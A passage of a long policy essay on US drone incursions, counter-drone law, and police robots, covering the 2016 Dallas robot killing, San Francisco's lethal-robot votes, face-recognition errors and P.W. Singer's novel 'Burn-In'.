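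The World Cup figures also count incursions regardless of the pilot's intent. Federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace at American venues by 20 June 2026, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*. Jay Stanley of the ACLU, who has taken part in policy discussions with security officials, says they told him that officers can resolve virtually all illegal flights by finding the pilot and talking to them.

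The unexplained drone sightings that began in New Jersey in November 2024 and spread across the Northeast show how unreliable public reports can be. Brett Feddersen, a former senior FAA official, told the defence news site The War Zone in *What Were The New Jersey Drones?* that people had been reporting ordinary aircraft as mysterious drones. He largely agreed that there was no evidence of large-scale incursions, even though he works for a company that sells counter-drone equipment and had a business reason to say the opposite.

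Some intrusions in those weeks were real. A Navy official confirmed that unidentified drones had repeatedly entered restricted airspace over a weapons station, according to CSIS's *Why Are There So Many Unexplained Drones Flying Over the United States?*. The 12th Flying Training Wing's *Joint Staff addresses drones over New Jersey military installations* (2024) reported that the military's Joint Staff acknowledged sightings over two installations in the state but called them typical. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2025) found that the government couldn't monitor trends adequately and recommended a single database for drone activity over critical infrastructure. Singer lists no article about the sightings among his publications.

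### Who may identify a drone, and who may stop it

Remote identification, or Remote ID, is meant to work like a licence plate. The FAA requires drones to broadcast a serial number, which anyone nearby can pick up with a phone app, but only the authorities can look up the owner. This helps police find a careless pilot, but it will do much less against a smuggler because it depends on the pilot's cooperation.

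Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime, and jamming or intercepting its signals can break other laws. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from some of these laws so that they could protect certain sites. Local police generally had to rely on those agencies. In The Cipher Brief's *The Advance of Deadly Drone Technology*, an interview from about 2019, Singer complained that officials had ignored an obvious trend for over a decade and then improvised. He was talking mainly about the military, but domestic law changed just as slowly.

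Congress extended counter-drone powers to state and local police and prison agencies in the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025. Under a federal rule that took effect on 1 July 2026, officers who pass an online course may detect and track drones and warn their pilots. To jam, seize or destroy drones, officers must attend a two-week course at an FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, or a shorter one if they work only in prisons. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that officers with only the online certificate may not take a drone down even in an emergency, and that a department must normally notify the FBI 30 days before an operation in which it might stop a drone.

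That timetable suits a scheduled event such as a football match, but it is less useful against a drone that turns up unannounced, though prisons and other permanent sites can get approval for up to a year at a time. By 1 July the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, about one in 450 of the state and local agencies Singer counted in 2013. Walsh (2026) reported in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* that 29 governors asked for more training in October. The local powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them.

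The federal government has started the planning that Singer asked for in 2010. In November 2026, five departments agreed on a common process for evaluating and using counter-drone equipment. They did not identify any single new or imminent threat in the announcement, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

### Who ends up with the drones?

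Singer thought cheap drones would strengthen individuals and small groups against the state. By contrast, Stanley (2026) argues in *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, an ACLU report published in March, that American rules are turning drones into a tool for police, government agencies and large companies, while ordinary people find it harder to buy or fly them.

On buying, he cites the ban on foreign-made drones that the Trump administration introduced in December 2025. The Chinese company DJI reportedly had about 80% of the American market, and Stanley sees little prospect of American firms matching its prices. Skydio, which Singer has advised, tried to sell to consumers but retreated to the police market. Stanley calls the ban total, but a July 2026 fact sheet from the Federal Communications Commission, *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*, refers more narrowly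 to "certain" foreign-produced drones and components. Either way, the ban is an odd version of the access law Singer wanted, because it restricts drones by where they were made, regardless of who is buying them.

Stanley points to a federal order that treated any flight over moving immigration-enforcement vehicles as a violation of "national defense airspace". An American who used a drone to film an immigration convoy, as the Polish protesters did with riot police, could be breaking that order. He also expects the planned rules for long-distance flights to favour delivery companies, and thinks private firms might decide who flies when a news crew and a delivery drone want the same airspace.

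Parts of his case are weaker. The import ban hurts police too, since DJI supplied about 80% of the public-safety market, and officers have complained to Stanley that losing foreign drones would cripple their programmes. He also wrote that the new local powers to take down drones lacked checks and balances. The July rule has since added some, including reports within 48 hours and a ban on using the powers "solely" to interfere with people exercising First Amendment rights. But "solely" weakens that ban, because an officer who dislikes being filmed can usually cite safety as a second reason.

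Singer was describing what individuals can do with drones and Stanley is describing what they can legally do, so they are partly talking about different people. Flight limits restrict only people who obey them, so journalists may stop using drones while smugglers continue. If that happens, drones will still empower individuals, but mostly the ones Singer warned about.

Prices and registrations over the next few years should help show whether Stanley was right. Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, a year before the ban, and many of those will soon need replacing. If private registrations stay steady and replacements stay affordable, his prediction about buying will look wrong. The reports that police must now file after stopping a drone could test the other half of his prediction, if the government publishes enough detail to show whether the pilots were smugglers,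 careless hobbyists or people filming the police.

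## What should a police robot be allowed to do?

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Xavier Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas, and other officers cornered him in a garage. They negotiated with him for two hours, according to Justia Verdict's *What's the Matter With "Bomb Robots"?* (2016). Then they put a pound of C-4 on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot up to him and detonated the explosive. As far as anyone knew, American police had never before deliberately killed someone with a robot.

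Singer knew of a precedent from Iraq, having interviewed a soldier for *Wired for War* whose unit had taped a Claymore mine to a small surveillance robot and driven it down an alley to kill an insurgent. In *First robot to kill a civilian?*, written for CNN within days of the Dallas killing, Singer (2016) called the killing "a big first" but was mostly reassuring, and he declined to second-guess the police. A person had controlled both the robot and the explosive, he wrote, so the case was quite different from the debated weapons that choose their own targets. Nobody had designed the robot as a weapon, and no manual or doctrine covered its use as one.

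He also thought it was too early to predict a future of lethal police robots. Police forces already owned this kind of machine, so its use in Dallas could not cause it to spread. Police also do not always repeat what they have done once. In 1985, Philadelphia police dropped explosives by helicopter on a building occupied by the group MOVE, and the fire killed 11 people, but the tactic never became common. Singer's main advice was to decide separately whether to take the human out of a vehicle and whether to put a weapon on it. For example, police helicopters carry no missiles, and police drones don't need to either.

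A month later he sounded more worried. In an article for Vox, reprinted as Security World's *Robocops Are Here. It's Time To Create Rules*, he noted that Johnson was contained, and that police could perhaps have waited him out or sent the robot in with a stun grenade. In July he had cited the lack of any doctrine as one reason Dallas was unlike the "killer robots" people feared, but by August he saw it as part of the problem, because police had made the decision in the middle of a standoff with no policy to guide them. In February 2017 he told The World that he was "not comfortable" with every small police department working this out for itself.

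His July caution about precedents has held up fairly well. Pete Blair, who runs a police training centre at Texas State University, told PBS's *Robot delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first* that people tend to follow an example once someone sets it. Two years after Dallas, police in Maine used a robot to set off explosives that flattened a house in the small town of Dixmont, according to Bangor Daily News' *The aftermath of Maine police exploding a man's house with a bomb* (2018). Michael Grendell came out of the house, and officers shot him when he kept walking towards them with a gun. He survived and sued, and Bangor Daily News (2022) reported a $400,000 settlement. But in February 2023 Dallas was still the only known case of local police in the United States killing someone with a robot, according to Fortune (2023).

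### One more means of force?

Many people thought the police killing by robot in Dallas required no new rules. Roberts (2016), in *Why It's Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot*, argued that the killing was lawful. Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, thought the same policy should govern lethal force whether officers use it in person or from a distance, although he worried about the method becoming routine. Police and robotics experts interviewed for Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* considered the method neither new nor sinister.

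If police may shoot a man who is about to kill someone, it is hard to see why they should have to stand in front of him to do it. But police usually justify deadly force by the danger they are in, and an officer steering a robot from behind a wall is in much less danger. When a presenter raised this objection in Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, an ethicist named Jenkins called it a natural thought but said the police had a good answer, since they also use force to protect civilians and hostages.

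That answer works for a hostage-taker but is less helpful in Dallas, where the police chief, David Brown, said that other options would have exposed "our officers" to grave danger. That depends on whether officers had to go in at all, and Singer's August article suggests that they may not have. A robot makes it safer for police to wait out a cornered man as well as to kill him. It can carry a camera or a stun grenade, and Singer mentions standoffs in which police robots delivered pizza. So a department that allows deadly force only as a last resort should need it less often once it owns a robot, even if the rule stays the same.

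Explosives also endanger property and bystanders, whether a robot, a helicopter or an officer delivers them. The MOVE bombing burned down much of a neighbourhood, and the Dixmont charge destroyed a house. In 2011, police in Tennessee accidentally set fire to a mobile home with tear-gas grenades strapped to a robot. Because these risks come from the payload, a rule about explosives would deal with them better than a rule about robots.

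### San Francisco votes twice

San Francisco publicly debated the use of lethal police robots, which Dallas had not had time to do. A new California law required local governments to set policies on military-grade police equipment, so in the autumn of 2022 the city's police asked its Board of Supervisors for permission to kill with robots when lives were at imminent risk and they had no better option. They had 12 working robots that could carry explosives. According to Fortune, they cited Dallas and the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, in which a man firing from a hotel room killed 58 people. Las Vegas was a poor example, because the gunman killed himself before police could subdue him.

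The supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3 in late November. A week later, they unanimously reversed themselves, banned lethal robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee (Crowe, 2022, *Developing policies for cops using robots with lethal force*).

This partly addresses Singer's worry about local departments. The state made San Francisco decide in public and before an emergency, but left the decision itself to the city. But the board went from 8–3 in favour to unanimously against in a week, so it could change its mind again, and other cities may decide differently.

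The Policing Project at New York University's law school wants firmer rules. Under its model rules in *Accountability*, regulations would specify how police may use robots instead of leaving this to individual discretion, and police would have to disclose each deployment. Max Isaacs, the project's director of technology law, told *Governing* that most American departments have no standards for drones and robots. Most agencies that fly drones do seem to have a written drone policy, but it may not cover ground robots.

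### Tasers and tear gas

The harder decisions may be about weapons that are not meant to kill. In his 2013 Brookings paper, Singer reported that police in Texas were interested in a drone with a shotgun that fired "less than lethal" rounds, and complained that the voluntary codes of the time covered armed drones too briefly. As he put it, one person's shotgun or taser is "another person's unarmed drone". In 2015, North Dakota passed a law that let police drones carry Tasers, tear gas and other nonlethal weapons, according to Truthdig's *Killer Robots Pose Potential Problems for Future Policing*.

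Singer set out the dilemma in his CNN piece without resolving it. Tasers arguably save lives when they replace guns, but officers may use them more often than they would have used guns. A robot could strengthen both effects, because an officer who isn't in danger has less reason to shoot but also less reason to hesitate before using a nonlethal weapon.

EFF opposes putting any weapon on a police robot or drone, including tear gas, whether a person or software controls it. It expects mission creep, in which police get a tool for extreme emergencies and end up using it at protests or for petty crime. Its example is the Stingray, a device that imitates a phone tower. Police have hardly used explosives this way so far, which doesn't support that fear, but explosives are a bad test of mission creep because police have no reason to use them for petty crime. Tear gas is a much better test, since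 police have long used it on crowds.

### A robot stops the wrong person

A person made every decision in Dallas and Dixmont. In 2020 Singer discussed machines that make some decisions themselves, telling Task & Purpose in *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI* that they raise three questions people had never really had to face. The first, machine permissibility, concerns what a robot may do on its own, such as what information it may collect, where it may go and whom it may kill. The second, machine accountability, concerns who owns its data and who answers for its mistakes. The third, machine rights, concerns what people may do to the machine, despite the name.

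A law review article, *Policing Police Robots*, predicts that some police robots will be able to use force on people, and suggests that suspects might be hurt less often if robots help with arrests. A patrol robot that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people might match a man on his way to work with someone else's photograph, block his path and hold him until officers arrive.

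A face-recognition match might justify asking an officer to take a look, but it is a poor reason to let a robot hold anyone, because even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 10,000 people pass the robot in a day and five of them are wanted. If it recognises all five and mistakes only one in every 1,000 of the others for someone on the list, it will flag about 15 people, ten of them wrongly. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate on innocent people. The mistakes would probably not be spread evenly, since Star Tribune notes that face-recognition systems have been better at identifying white faces than others. Some states restrict face recognition by police drones, but a law written for aircraft may not cover a robot on the pavement.

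Holding someone accountable raises the same problem Singer described with drone accidents, where a software error fits none of the causes that aviation law recognizes. Here the camera worked, the operator followed the manual and the weather played no part. The mistake might come from the vendor's training data, the threshold the department chose for a match, or an old photograph that a third agency never deleted. Singer added that software companies often leave customers to find the errors, and that people run programs in conditions the designers never planned for. A face-matching program tested in good light might do badly on a wet street at night. Singer also cited an automated anti-aircraft gun in South Africa that shot nine soldiers during a training exercise, apparently because of a software fault.

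The man on his way to work may not need to know which of these went wrong. Truthdig quotes the view that an unjustified detention by a robot is the tort of false imprisonment, and that whoever uses the robot is "responsible for all of the different things it might do". The man would have to show that the police held him without legal grounds, and the police and the vendor could argue about the code afterwards. His bigger obstacle might be the immunity that protects American officers from many civil-rights suits unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was illegal, since there may be no earlier case about a robot.

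Singer (2016) argued in *Humans Can't Escape Killer Robots, but Humans Can Be Held Accountable* that people must stay responsible for what robots do in war. The index on his website lists a 2024 article with much the same message about AI weapons. The principle applies to police robots too, but a court would still have to decide whether the operator, the police chief or the vendor is responsible.

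The question of machine rights comes up if the man pushes past the robot. He may be resisting arrest if it counts as an officer, but has at most damaged some property if it counts as equipment. Singer said the US military had already decided that its uncrewed systems have the same right of self-defence as crewed ones, so a drone may fire back. That rule would be dangerous in domestic policing. Police may use force in self-defence because an officer's life is worth protecting. A city can replace a robot, so letting one hurt people to protect itself would put the city's budget ahead of their safety.

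### "Burn-In" and the rule of the real

Singer gave that interview to promote *Burn-In* (2020), a novel he wrote with August Cole, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. The novel follows Lara Keegan, an FBI agent in a future Washington. After she narrowly stops a bombing at Union Station, the FBI has her test a police robot called TAMS, the Tactical Autonomous Mobility System, and they go after a terrorist who uses new technology to tear the country apart. Keegan wears glasses that scan every face and sometimes show the person's arrest record. Drones belonging to news crews, criminals and curious people are always overhead.

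The authors call this kind of writing "useful fiction". Every technology in it must already be in use or exist as a prototype that someone plans to deploy, and endnotes give the evidence. Every cyberattack in the book has happened or been shown at a hacking conference. Singer described TAMS as the software of Siri or Alexa combined with the hardware of military robots and Boston Dynamics' acrobatic machines, all "moved forward".

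The rule keeps out magic, but it doesn't make the story likely. The novelist Daniel H. Wilson, in an endorsement on Singer's website, calls the book "our maximum probability future". But if a plot needs ten technologies to be in wide use by the same year, and each independently has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Prototypes also fail for ordinary reasons such as price and maintenance. The authors deliberately give the story no date, partly because a dated prediction may age badly, so the story can't be checked against a particular year. Singer said he hoped the book would help prevent some of what it describes, which makes it even harder to judge as a forecast.

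Useful fiction probably gets more attention than nonfiction. Singer says that *Ghost Fleet* (2015), an earlier novel he wrote with Cole about a war with China, got him invited to brief in the White House Situation Room when his nonfiction had not. He said nobody recommends a good PowerPoint to read on holiday. He also noted that the Navy has a $3.6 billion ship programme called Ghost Fleet, though the shared name is weak evidence that the book changed anyone's plans.

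### Lawyers out of work

Job loss was already part of Singer's argument in 2013. He cited an MIT study that attributed the loss of as many as six million jobs in a decade to automation, and he warned that people who saw robots as a threat to their livelihoods would distrust them even more. He also joked that lawyers would stay busy, but in *Burn-In*, seven years later, AI has taken the work of Keegan's husband, a lawyer.

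By 2020 Singer was quoting an Oxford study of 702 occupations, which found 47% of American jobs at risk of replacement or displacement over the following 20 years. He was careful to say "at risk", which does not mean lost, but the novel describes a country where much of that displacement has happened and millions are angry. Two related articles in The Daily Beast described that anger spreading to the streets. The first, with "Rioting on the Washington Mall" in its title, came out on 25 May 2020, the day a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. The second, about protests of the future, came out on 7 June, when protests were already going on across the country. The unrest that summer was over police violence and race, though, and had little to do with automation.

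The novel *Burn-In* brings together privacy and unemployment, which Singer's policy papers mostly treat as separate problems. In it, the police take a robot among crowds who have good reason to hate robots. A city considering sending a robot to a demonstration might learn something from the novel.

### Is it a problem that TAMS is likeable?

Singer insists that TAMS is a tool, like a car or a toaster, and that the book never calls it a character, though the blurb on his website promises "a new type of partnership". Yet he expects readers to treat it as a character, and to like it. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan held funerals for bomb-disposal robots, and some ran out under machine-gun fire to rescue a vehicle stuck in the mud. Keegan, a former Marine who worked with robots, tells herself not to be like those soldiers, but slowly comes to trust TAMS.

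This is probably the novel's most useful point about policy. Many proposals for police AI rely on a human to check the machine's suggestions. If Keegan, who knows the danger, ends up trusting her robot, a tired officer will not question a face match. A department could respond by making officers record their own reasons for a stop before they see the robot's.

But a thriller in which the heroine needs her robot to catch a terrorist is bound to make the robot look worth having. Readers see the face-scanning glasses mainly from the point of view of the agent wearing them, and the man stopped by mistake would describe them differently. When the Task & Purpose interviewer asked where the lawmakers were and whether they would ban drones, Singer talked about Clearview, a face-recognition company whose app its backers had used at parties, and then about his three questions, without saying what the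 law should be.

The endorsements on his website don't address this either. They come from two thriller and screen writers and a retired admiral, who calls the book a human story with great characters. Robert Neller, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, also endorsed it, and Singer said Neller was pleased to find one of his own reforms in the plot. Singer has also consulted for the FBI, where his heroine works. None of this makes the book propaganda, and a helpful robot was a better choice than a villainous one because it is the kind a city would buy. Readers could have told themselves that their own police would never buy a villainous one.

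Real police robots are still a long way from TAMS. Built In's *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*, a survey from August 2025, describes a humanoid called Xiao Hu that Shanghai has tested at road junctions. It gives hand signals, tells pedestrians to stop at red lights and answers simple traffic questions. Software has advanced faster, and by 2026 ordinary chatbots could hold a far better conversation than the Siri of 2020. The crowded sky of *Burn-In* has only partly arrived. Police drones are now common in some American cities, but if Jay Stanley of the ACLU is right about where the rules are heading, news crews and curious neighbours will find it harder to fly their own.
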